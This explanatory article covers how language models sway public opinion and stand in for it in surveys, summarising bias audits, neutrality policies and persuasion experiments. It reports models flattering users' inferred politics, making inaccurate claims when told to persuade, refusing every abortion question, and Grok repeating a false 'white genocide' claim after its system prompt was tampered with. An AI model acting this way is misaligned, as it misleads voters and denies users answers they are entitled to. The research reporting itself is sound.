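# The ethics of language models that influence public opinion and stand in for it

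## How do language models influence the public, and how do they stand in for it?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on language models that their developers have trained further to converse and follow instructions. People use them to look things up, draft letters, catch up on the news and talk through decisions. Campaigners can also instruct a model to argue for a candidate or a cause. In all these uses, the model's output reaches members of the public, who may base their votes on answers that are slanted or incomplete.

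Pollsters, companies, campaigns and social scientists also use the same models to stand in for the public. They tell a model to answer a survey question as, say, a retired nurse in Ohio would, and repeat this for thousands of profiles. They then treat the tally as an estimate of what people think, without asking the people the model answers for.

A language model can mislead the people it talks to, or misreport the views of absent people it stands in for. A campaign can combine the two roles by testing its messages on simulated voters before sending them to real ones.

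### How many people the models reach

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), a summary of its September developer conference, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, listed more than a billion monthly users of its Gemini app in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, as Rijo reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Many more people see model-written answers in a search engine. Google's AI Mode, which answers searches this way, had also passed a billion monthly users by the time the company reported its second-quarter results, according to The Decoder.

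These numbers do not add up to a headcount, since many people use several products and the companies count over different periods. They also leave open how much of the talk concerns public affairs, and there surveys are more useful. About half of American adults (49%) have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, as Guskin and Schreier reported in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) from a survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Only 13% get news from one, according to the excerpt of Pew's findings that the Social Science Research Council published. Across 48 countries and territories, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, in figures from the Reuters Institute that the University of Oxford released. And 15% of American voters planned to ask chatbots for political information before the 2026 midterm elections, in a Change Research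 poll that the newsletter caucusai published as *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*

News and politics are therefore a minority use. But 13% of American adults is about 35 million people, and they are asking a handful of models.

### Where a model's opinions come from

At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far:

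P(next token | all the tokens before it)

A language model assigns nearly all the probability to "Paris" after "The capital of France is". It spreads the probability over many continuations after "The best way to cut crime is", because the people who wrote the training text disagreed. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one.

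A model at this stage is called a base model. It contains a mixture of other people's views on crime rather than a single view, and the opening words of a text affect which of those views appear in its output. For example, it will continue an opening in the style of a union newsletter differently from one in the style of a chamber of commerce.

The developer then post-trains the model. In the best-known method, people rate the model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the model until its answers score well. Post-training gives a raw text predictor its manner, its refusals and its usual way of handling contested questions. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, a guide for psychologists, warns that the process can introduce new biases. The score of an answer about immigration, for example, depends on who the raters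 are and what instructions the company gave them.

Training a model not to take sides does not remove the problem, because someone still has to decide which sides belong in a balanced summary and which facts need no hedging. A model's "opinion" here means a measurable tendency to produce one answer to a contested question more often than others, which does not require the model to believe anything.

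### How to make a silicon sample

Suppose a pollster wants to know whether adults in Ohio would support a cap on yearly rent increases. The pollster first needs to describe that population's ages, schooling, party loyalties and other traits, and how these traits combine. The best source is an existing survey of real people, because each respondent's answers show a set of traits that occur together in one person.

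The pollster then turns each bundle into a persona prompt, an instruction or opening text that tells the model whom to answer as. A short one might read:

> I am 52 years old. I am a woman and I live in Ohio. I finished high school. My politics are moderate and I lean Republican. A pollster wants to know if the state should cap yearly rent increases. My choices are "support", "oppose" and "not sure". I choose:

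The text breaks off for the model to complete. If the model has been post-trained for conversation, the pollster can instead tell it to answer as this woman would. Either way, the result is a simulated respondent. The pollster records the answer, or the probability the model gives each option, and repeats this with other profiles to collect hundreds or thousands of answers.

When language models stand in for people, seemingly minor choices can change the results, such as the wording, the order of the options and the version of the model. Lin describes an experiment in which Niszczota and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, play adults from the United States and South Korea. Only GPT-4 reproduced known personality differences between the countries.

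The last step is to weight the answers so that each kind of person counts in proportion to their share of the population:

estimated support = Σ P(support | profile) × P(profile)

The first factor comes from the model and the second from the census or a good survey. If 60% of adults have no degree and 40% have one, and the model's support rates for these groups are 50% and 70%, the estimate is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 58%. Weighting corrects for the fact that some kinds of people write far more of the training text than others. But it doesn't correct the model's support rates, so if the model is wrong about how people without degrees feel about rent, the 58% is wrong too.

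A digital twin is a model's simulation of one real person. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers give a model an archive of someone's past survey answers, interview transcripts and other personal information, then ask it to predict what that person would say. Two large projects recruited 1,000 and 2,058 people so that the researchers could compare the twins with the people they simulated. Unlike the woman in Ohio, who is nobody in particular, a twin represents a real person who may have views on what it says in their name.

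### Where the method came from

Two papers set out the idea of simulating people with language models within weeks of each other. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) describes reruns of classic experiments in which simulated participants differed only by surname and a title such as Mr or Ms. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle, Busby and colleagues used much richer profiles and introduced the field's vocabulary, including "silicon sample".

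Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, contained many biases, each matching some part of the population, whereas critics had treated a model's bias as a single thing. They held that the right backstory would bring out the right bias. They gave the name *algorithmic fidelity* to the degree to which the links between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in real groups, and they proposed four tests for it. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and should be able to infer the persona's traits from those answers. The answers should follow naturally from the backstory, and the relationships between traits, opinions and behaviour should match those in human data.

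In one study, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans, once for each person who had done the same in an earlier survey. The researchers then showed 2,873 people a mixture of human and GPT-3 lists. These judges thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, while random guessing would be right a third of the time.

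The second study used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. The researchers gave GPT-3 each respondent's traits and compared the presidential vote it predicted with the one the person reported.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | −1.3 |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | −4.5 |
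| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | +6.0 |

GPT-3 matched individual respondents' reported votes 85% to 89% of the time. In a third study, GPT-3 received eleven of a respondent's answers and supplied a twelfth. The strength of association between answers was close to the human pattern.

This is an impressive result for a 2020 model, but the vote test was easier than it looks because the backstories included party and ideology, which predict most votes. The match was 97% for strong partisans. For independents with no leaning, whom pollsters most need to learn about, it was 53% in 2020, hardly better than chance. The largest gap in the table is also for the only election held after GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. These studies used GPT-3 as a base model, so its fidelity may not carry over to assistants that have been through post-training.

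Argyle and colleagues claimed that a model's answers matched those of groups of people, not individuals, and mostly recommended using silicon samples to pilot questions before a study with people. They also wrote that researchers could use models when they have no human data, and this use caught on commercially.

Researchers use language models in place of survey respondents largely to save money. Fewer people agree to answer surveys than a generation ago, and finding those who will is slow. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* explains that a careful poll involves mailing letters to randomly chosen home addresses and offering a telephone option to people who are reluctant to answer online. The first GPT-3 study cost $29 to run on the model. Simulated respondents also don't tire during long questionnaires, and Hullman and colleagues cite proposals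 to use them to stand in for small minorities, elites who ignore pollsters, and people of the past.

By 2026, simulating public opinion had become a business. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) describes a company building simulated voters for a British mayoral race, to give canvassers suggestions street by street, and established pollsters selling synthetic panels to their clients. The news outlet Axios had already published one simulated figure, at first without labelling it as simulated. Pew does not use the method for its published findings. Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods, gives scientific reasons for this, and also argues that the point of a poll is to ask real people, an objection that would still apply if the models improved.

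### Some terms for reading the evidence

For a *probability sample*, researchers pick people at random from a near-complete list of the population, as Pew Research Center does with home addresses. People join an *opt-in sample* by choice, often through an advertisement that offers a reward. Opt-in polls can do well on simple questions about all adults, such as approval of the president. According to Pew, they have given wrong results about young adults and about rare behaviour and beliefs, such as support for political violence. If a silicon sample agrees with a poor survey, that is very little evidence that the simulation is accurate.

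*Sampling error* is the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p say yes, the usual 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin of error is about three percentage points. A pollster who generates a million simulated answers can reduce it to a tenth of a point and still be six points off, as GPT-3 was for 2020. The formula accounts for random sampling error but not for *bias*, the error that all the answers share. The expected squared error of an estimate is its bias squared plus its variance. Adding simulated respondents reduces only the variance, so a tiny margin of error doesn't show that a simulated poll is accurate.

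A *percentage-point* change is the difference between two percentages. The rise in chatbot use for news from 7% to 10% is three percentage points, though a headline writer could also call it growth of 43%.

Many experiments measure attitudes on a scale and report effects in *standard deviations*. A standard deviation is the typical distance of people's answers from the average. The effect is the difference between the average among people who saw a message and the average among those who did not, divided by the standard deviation. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25, and a conversation with a chatbot moves the average from 50 to 55, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. About 58% of those who had the conversation are now above the old average. For a yes-or-no question with an even split, a shift of five percentage points would be an effect of only 0.1 standard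 deviations.

### The concerns that follow

Both roles raise a concern about representation. Post-training gives a model's answers to the public a particular outlook, and few users had any say in choosing it. When a model stands in for the public, it may misrepresent a group's views, and even if its answers are accurate, nobody in the group chose it to represent them.

Manipulation is mainly a concern when a model speaks to the public. People change each other's minds all the time, and often should, so it is hard to say when a model's influence stops being honest argument. Models that simulate the public raise the concern too. Argyle and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model able to imitate a group faithfully could help someone target that group with misinformation.

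The last concern is what researchers owe to others. A scientist who replaces participants with a model spares them time and sometimes risk, but takes on a duty to show that the model's answers are meaningful and to tell readers where they came from. Researchers may also have duties to the people they simulate, who usually do not know they have been simulated.

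## Whose opinions does a language model express, and who decides?

When a user asks a chatbot about rent caps without giving it a persona, the answer resembles some people's views more than others'. Pollsters have already asked the public thousands of such questions, so researchers can measure whose views a model's answers resemble by giving it the same questions and comparing its answers with the public's.

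### Measuring the distance between a model and a population

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave to every option, which yields a spread of opinion like the one a survey finds in a country. They compared this spread with the answers of all respondents and of 60 groups, such as Republicans and people aged 65 and over.

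The comparison has to take account of the order of the options. If everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all", yet many standard measures would treat the two as equally wrong. Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, the least work it takes to turn one spread into the other. Moving a quarter of the answers by one option costs 0.25, and moving them by two options costs 0.5. For ordered options this comes to the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares:

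W = Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|

Here F(k) is the share of answers at option k or below. On a scale with N options, W can be at most N − 1, so

similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Suppose people split evenly over four options, while the model divides its probability between the middle two.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Model | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
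| People, cumulative | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Model, cumulative | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gap | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The gaps sum to 0.5. Dividing by 3 gives a distance of 0.17, so the similarity is 0.83. Both averages are 2.5, so comparing them would show no difference, even though the model never gives the answers that half the people chose.

A similarity of 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always picked option 4 would score 0.5 against an evenly split public. The scores are meaningful only in comparison with others, and Santurkar and colleagues provided some comparisons. Most of the models they tested were about as far from the American public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was.

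They also found a difference between base models and models that OpenAI had post-trained with human feedback. Two of their nine models show it:

| Similarity to | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative people | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| People with incomes under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| People with incomes of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

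Post-training moved the model's answers further from every group's opinions, but most of all from those of very conservative people, and more from those of the poor than the well-off. Much of the overall shift occurred because the answers became far less varied. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden 99% of the time, which is a caricature of Democrats, since real Democrats disagree with one another. On religion, however, the same model's answers were closest to those of conservatives.

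A companion study by Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, looked beyond the United States. The researchers gave 2,556 questions from cross-national surveys to a model from Anthropic, their employer and the maker of the Claude models. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. When the questions were in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers were still not closest to those of people who speak these languages. Durmus and colleagues used a different measure from Santurkar and colleagues, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores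 the order of the options, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

### Do the results survive outside a multiple-choice test?

All these models are long obsolete, and the method has a weakness even with newer models, because people rarely ask a chatbot to reply with a single letter. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledged that a lean in multiple-choice answers might not carry over to conversation. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues made this criticism of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz that places people on a left-right and a libertarian-authoritarian axis. They compared a model's result to a spinning arrow because it moved when they changed the wording of the prompt. Work cited in Barmettler's *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) partly answers the criticism, since it found that the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and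 the phrasing under 2%. That would make rankings of models fairly reliable, even if the exact position of each model remains uncertain.

Several teams have since changed the test. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, kept the multiple-choice questions but varied the asker's stated identity. With no identity stated, six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan Pew questions. When the researchers added a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican who wanted the model's view, the share fell to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%.

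Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the response is so lopsided because the models already treat a bare survey question as coming from a liberal. When they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear, without stating the asker's identity, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time. When asked to describe the asker, the models mostly described a researcher, pollster or academic. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, a bias test partly measures *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to.

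The finding is important, but it doesn't explain away the lean. A model's report of what an asker wants is just another output, and may not reflect the process behind its answers. The sentence about being a conservative may also work as an instruction to answer like one, which Törnberg and Schimmel accept as part of the explanation. When they tried askers with no stated politics, such as a retiree filling in a survey or a student doing civics homework, the answers hardly changed. Someone who asks one of these questions without revealing their politics will probably get the left-leaning answer.

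Barmettler tested models on real decisions as well as abstract policy questions. On a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions, 66 models landed left of the centre of the Swiss parliament. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums and had them vote yes or no. The models' agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower on the referendums. Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), voted yes on only three of the 48, rejecting progressive and conservative proposals alike. The votes are still one-word answers, and part of the shift comes from replacing a four-point scale with a two-way choice. Even so, the results make it hard to treat "left-leaning" as a fixed trait that appears in every task. Some models' votes also changed with the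 language of the question. A model from the French company Mistral gave the same vote in all four Swiss languages only half the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4.

Other researchers let the models write freely. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a Swedish team had six models write some 148,000 essays, arguments and social media posts on 107 issues in that year's Swedish election. The models favoured no party and tended towards the middle of Swedish politics, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). GPT mostly wrote balanced texts, while Grok departed from the rest on migration, crime and gender. The results were different in an American test, the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), which used more than two dozen questions. The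 model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often, on average.

Four months later, the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used its interface for software developers, and that the results do not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That is a fair point about how often voters will see such answers, but it does not explain why two models given the same question split almost entirely by party. Schaul's findings on Grok do not contradict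 Convovo's, because laying out arguments on an issue and naming a candidate are different tasks.

Even free-text answers depend on how the tester words the request. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), Grok 4.3 went along with a pro-Russian stance more readily when another model had written the prompts than when they came from fixed templates.

The most realistic test so far, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), used 7,500 whole conversations with six systems. A scripted user revealed a political outlook over several turns of small talk, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a straight answer. Two models scored each answer from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda counted an answer that described both sides without endorsing either as a refusal, and treated refusals as results in their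 own right.

GPT-5.5 took a position on abortion in 93% of its answers. They averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones, so it agreed with the liberals but offered the conservatives a compromise. Google's Gemma refused all 900 times. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of its answers to everyone else, and those positions included both sides. Grok 4.3 refused 85% of the time, and its other answers averaged about 4 for strong liberals and close to 0 for strong conservatives. The figures for the systems that mostly refused are based on few answers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were also the two graders, but the main results held with either grader alone.

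Timoneda's design reveals differences that a single bias score hides. A model that always refuses, a model that gives everyone a balanced answer, and a model that tells liberals and conservatives what each group likes to hear can all average 5, but only the second gives any user a 5. Five of the six systems gave every user the same firm answer on climate change and Nazism. All six agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so an inability to flatter doesn't explain their restraint on abortion.

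### Who sets the slant?

A language model's opinions come first from its training text. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models from both companies resembled the same groups (moderate, lower-income, Protestant or Catholic), perhaps because the developers had collected similar snapshots of the internet. Post-training then shifted OpenAI's models towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people. These groups roughly matched the raters OpenAI had described for an earlier model, almost none of whom were 65 or over. Santurkar and colleagues did not claim to have recovered the raters' opinions, since OpenAI had not published who rated its commercial models. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of human-feedback training in Anthropic's model and found, to their surprise, no strong effect on whose opinions it matched. Post-training can therefore change a model's politics a lot,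 but does not always do so.

Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a developer who trains a model to score well with raters also trains it to agree with users. This is the usual explanation for the sycophancy in Törnberg and Schimmel's results.

Raters follow company rules as well as their own taste. These rules cover which questions have a right answer, when to refuse and how to treat a user who is wrong. Timoneda points out that, after training, companies can also add a filter that blocks or rewrites answers, or a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's first message. A chatbot that searches the web also inherits the slant of what it finds. In Convovo's test, a Christian conservative voter guide turned up in 39% of Grok's answers.

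A small change to a model's instructions can change what it tells the public. On 14 May 2025, people who asked Grok about baseball and other unrelated subjects on X, Musk's social network, got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that the country's white minority faces extermination. xAI said someone had altered the system prompt of Grok's account on X without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company said this broke its policies, but did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to monitor the replies around the clock.

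One person had edited a few lines of text without retraining the model, and users noticed within hours because the result was absurd. A more careful editor, who changed only the answers to questions about South Africa, might have gone undetected for much longer. A company can also shift a model's answers slowly and openly by changing its declared aims. xAI's leadership presented Grok as an alternative to "woke" assistants and promised in 2023 to make it more neutral after a test placed it on the left. By 2025, Timoneda writes, Grok's answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right.

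Governments also shape models' answers. China's rules for generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national unity. The European Union's AI Act regulates transparency and large-scale risks and mostly leaves political content alone. But a company's location does not determine all of its model's answers. Chinese and Western models took similar positions on Barmettler's Swiss questionnaire. Chinese censors have little reason to care about Swiss taxes and health insurance, however, so this result is little evidence of how the models would answer questions about Taiwan.

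### What companies and the US government promise

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version in force during Timoneda's study had sections headed "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits", before OpenAI reorganised the document around five broad values in October 2026. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) rejects multiple-choice quizzes as too far from real use and instead describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased from five political angles. A model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

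GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier OpenAI models. Emotionally charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias, but that total includes responses on non-political subjects such as recipes and code. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI used GPT-5 itself to grade the responses against the company's own definition of bias.

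For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave six models pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as an essay for each party's health policy, and had a model grade whether the two replies showed equal depth, engagement and evidence. Over 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in a check GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the pairs, more often than human graders agreed with each other in a similar exercise (85%). The comparison is not quite level, because Anthropic ran Claude with its system prompt, which asks for balance, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt.

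Grok's 96% seems inconsistent with Convovo's figure of 92% of answers for Republicans, and the difference between versions may not fully explain it. Anthropic's method measures how well a model helps each side, not which side it would choose. A speechwriter can likewise draft equally good speeches for both parties and still vote for one of them. The method also assesses one reply at a time, so it would miss the pattern that Timoneda found, in which Claude took positions when talking with strong conservatives but with almost nobody else. Neither company's published rules cover how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred from the conversation. Anthropic's standards apply only to its own products, and businesses that build on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values within Anthropic's usage policy.

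These publications appeared under political pressure. Fortune (2025) reported on Anthropic's in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". On 23 July 2025 President Trump had signed an order setting two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first is that models must answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty. The second is that they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the second principle partly by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

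The order covers only government purchases, so companies can still sell other models to the public. A company that wants federal contracts may still prefer to maintain one model rather than two. Schaul reported in June 2026 that the order had made Democrats fear a tilt to the right. Their fear has some basis, because the order's example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause of one side. Its disclosure provision is easier to defend, since people of any party can check a published system prompt for slant.

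### What should a model's answers represent?

The order and both companies set *neutrality* as the goal, meaning that the model takes no side on contested questions and serves each side equally well. Critics object that somebody must first decide that abortion is contested and that human-caused warming is not. Declining to answer doesn't avoid that decision. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes an earlier Model Spec's concession that refusing to discuss a topic "is itself a form of agenda". A defender of neutrality can accept these objections and ask only for equal treatment of two named sides, which is possible and which anyone can test by swapping the sides and comparing the replies. But that test requires a list of contested questions and doesn't settle who should write it.

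A second ideal is for the model to *match the population's spread of views*, so that if 60% of people support a policy, 60% of its answers do. Santurkar and colleagues built a measure of this match but warned against using it as a target, because a perfect match would also reproduce the public's prejudices. A person who asked twice might also get opposite answers, and neither would show how opinion is divided. It would be better for the model to describe the split and give the evidence where the majority is wrong on a fact. Someone would still have to decide which public to describe, since Swedes and Americans place the political centre differently.

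*Presenting the reasonable range* means that the model sets out every position a sensible person might hold, in terms its supporters would accept. The dispute is over which positions count as reasonable. A company that leaves out a view in effect declares it unfit for discussion, for a billion users at once, and the people who hold it have nowhere to appeal. Newspaper editors make similar exclusions every day, but their readers can buy another paper and see what was missing, while a chatbot user sees only one private answer. A developer could respond by publishing its rule, which might be to include any position that a party in the legislature or a sizeable share of the public holds, and to correct its factual errors. People would argue about the rule, but that is better than having to guess what it is.

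The last option is to *let users choose*. OpenAI already offers settings for tone and style, which it says do not change the facts, and a developer could add one for political outlook. Santurkar and colleagues feared that models which adapt to a group's views would deepen polarisation and create echo chambers. Timoneda's conversations suggest that models already adapt to some extent, without anyone choosing it, when users reveal their politics in passing. An explicit setting would at least be visible, and a user could switch it off or ask for the other side's case. However, many people never change a setting, so the developer still has to pick a default. The strongest case is for presenting the range of reasonable positions, which gives users more to read but lets them choose between the positions themselves.

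## How far can language models change people's political views?

The slant of a model's answers matters more if those answers change people's minds. Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers pay people to discuss a political topic with a model instructed to persuade them. These experiments measure the effect of such a conversation on participants, but can't show how often people would have one in ordinary life. A field experiment from November 2026 suggests that they rarely would.

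### When researchers arrange the conversation

The largest survey experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), collected 76,977 responses from British adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation, so an effect of ten points is a gap in average ratings and does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

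The best-known models shifted people's political views by roughly 9 to 12 points in conversations that averaged nine minutes. For people who talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the shift remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model persuasive. Larger models were more persuasive, and among models given the same post-training, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training added 1.8 points. Post-training can matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers then trained a second program to predict how persuasive each possible reply would be. At every turn the model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open models, and it made the smaller one, which can run on a laptop,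 about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a highly persuasive model without any company's permission.

Tailoring the argument to each person's politics, background and stated reasons added only 0.4 points, despite years of alarm about microtargeting. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and it found no clear gain from interaction. In Hackenburg's experiments, however, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Length may explain part of that gap, since several rounds of conversation have room for far more argument than 200 words.

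In a *Nature* paper of December 2025, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested whether language models could persuade voters in real elections. Before the 2024 presidential election, they had 2,306 Americans talk with a model that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). One of the researchers told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, the shift averaged ten points, according to Brewminate, which credits *Nature*'s news coverage. Americans may have been harder to move because they already knew a lot about both candidates.

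Rand told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but was much bigger than one would expect from a video advertisement. The team estimated that it was about four times the effect of advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. But that estimate compares people in this study with people who took part in different studies years earlier.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared models with a campaign advertisement. In August 2025 they showed some Americans a video of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. Others discussed the policy with one of four models. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by an average of 20.3. Unlike Hackenburg's figures, these count people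 who switched to supporting the policy.

On the minimum wage, the models had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video advertisement. That comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used a result from their earlier work, adjusted for differences between the samples. Both comparisons are also uneven. A typical conversation contained 614 words from the model, far more than anyone can speak in a minute, but a campaign can show its video to people who would never start a conversation about college fees.

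In a second experiment, with 6,157 people, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 18.7 points, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. The differences between models ranked next to each other are within the margin of error, although Claude came first and Grok last on both issues. The models almost never refused to argue for one side. The only notable exception was a conversation in which Claude discussed both sides instead. A model trained not to share its own view of immigration may still be willing to argue for anyone else's.

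### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight ways of instructing a model to persuade, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. They then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

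Many of these claims were false. A model with web access rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) told to use facts, compared with other instructions | more persuasive | 62%, down from 78% |
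| GPT-4o of March 2025, compared with August 2024 | +3.5 points | down 12.5 points |
| Open models choosing the reply with the best prediction | +2.3 points | down 2.2 points |

The researchers estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in a typical condition.

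The evidence suggests that lying does not itself make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large open model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors probably arise because a model instructed to produce many facts runs out of good ones and keeps making claims. If so, a developer could in principle remove the errors and keep the persuasion, but could not rely on the audience to spot them. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate.

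In all three countries that Lin, Rand and colleagues studied, models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the right, according to Nature Asia, even though the researchers had instructed them to stick to facts. A voter who talks to both campaigns' chatbots could therefore get less accurate information from one of them, even if neither campaign intended it.

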